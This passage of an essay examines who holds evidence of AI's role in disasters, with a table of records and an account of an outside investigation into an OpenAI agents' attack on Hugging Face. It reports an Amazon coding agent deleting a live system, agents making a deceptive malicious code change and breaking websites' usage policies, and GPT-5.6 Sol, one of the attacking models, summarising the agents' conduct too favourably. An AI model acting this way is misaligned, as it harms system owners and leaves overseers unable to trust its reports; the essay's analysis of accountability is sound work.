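After a secret military error involving AI, the first explanation would probably be human error or old intelligence, as it was after the strike on the school in Minab. In that case, Bloomberg reported over-reliance on AI about six months after officials had played down the role of new technology. After a delay that long, many people would already have settled on an explanation. Even an accepted link to AI might not lead to restraint, because the American military has responded by using more AI to check its intelligence.

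If AI caused a routine software failure, the company would probably call it a bug or a user's mistake, as Amazon did when its coding agent deleted a live system. Customers are used to outages and might not ask whether AI wrote the code. But people can also blame AI too readily. The Homeland Security secretary suspected that AI had caused the outages of November 2026, based on a claim by an unnamed contact.

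### Who holds the evidence

The table lists the records that could reveal AI's part in each kind of disaster.

| Disaster | Most useful records | Who has them |
|---|---|---|
| Biological attack | The attacker's conversations with a model | The AI company, if it kept them, or only the attacker if the model ran privately |
| Cyberattack | Traces on the network, and the agent's reasoning and commands | The victim has the traces, and whoever ran the agent has the rest |
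| Military error | The target record, the software's proposal and the officer's approval | The armed forces that carried out the strike |
| Software failure | The history of the code and of the tools used to write it | The software's supplier |
| Market failure | Orders, and the instructions given to trading agents | Exchanges, brokers and trading firms |
| Agents beyond control | Full transcripts, and the model itself | The developer or operator |

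In most of these cases, an organisation that might be to blame holds at least some of the evidence. It can delay publication, choose what to release or describe the cause in the way that suits it best. According to Fortune, OpenAI didn't say in its statement about the wiki when it had learned of the incident. The company argued that the AI industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had unusually good access, but OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact any non-public information. They couldn't question the main model. Their remit also excluded whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, so they couldn't test OpenAI's claim that the attack was an outlier.

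OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 selected transcripts for it. It later invited the investigators back twice, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and substantially revised their report as a result. If OpenAI had wanted to limit the investigation, it could have stopped after the first visit.

The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Nobody could read so many long transcripts in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, did most of the analysis. Its analysis sometimes made the agents look better than it should have. For example, its summary of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code didn't make clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators found no case of it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

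The investigators also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, a conflict any similar group would face. They wrote that this concern influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

People outside a company can still find some evidence. Cable and colleagues used public web archives that had recorded agents' requests to websites. The records showed agents breaking some sites' explicit usage policies, but didn't include the agents' instructions or private reasoning, which only the organisation that ran the agents could have supplied.
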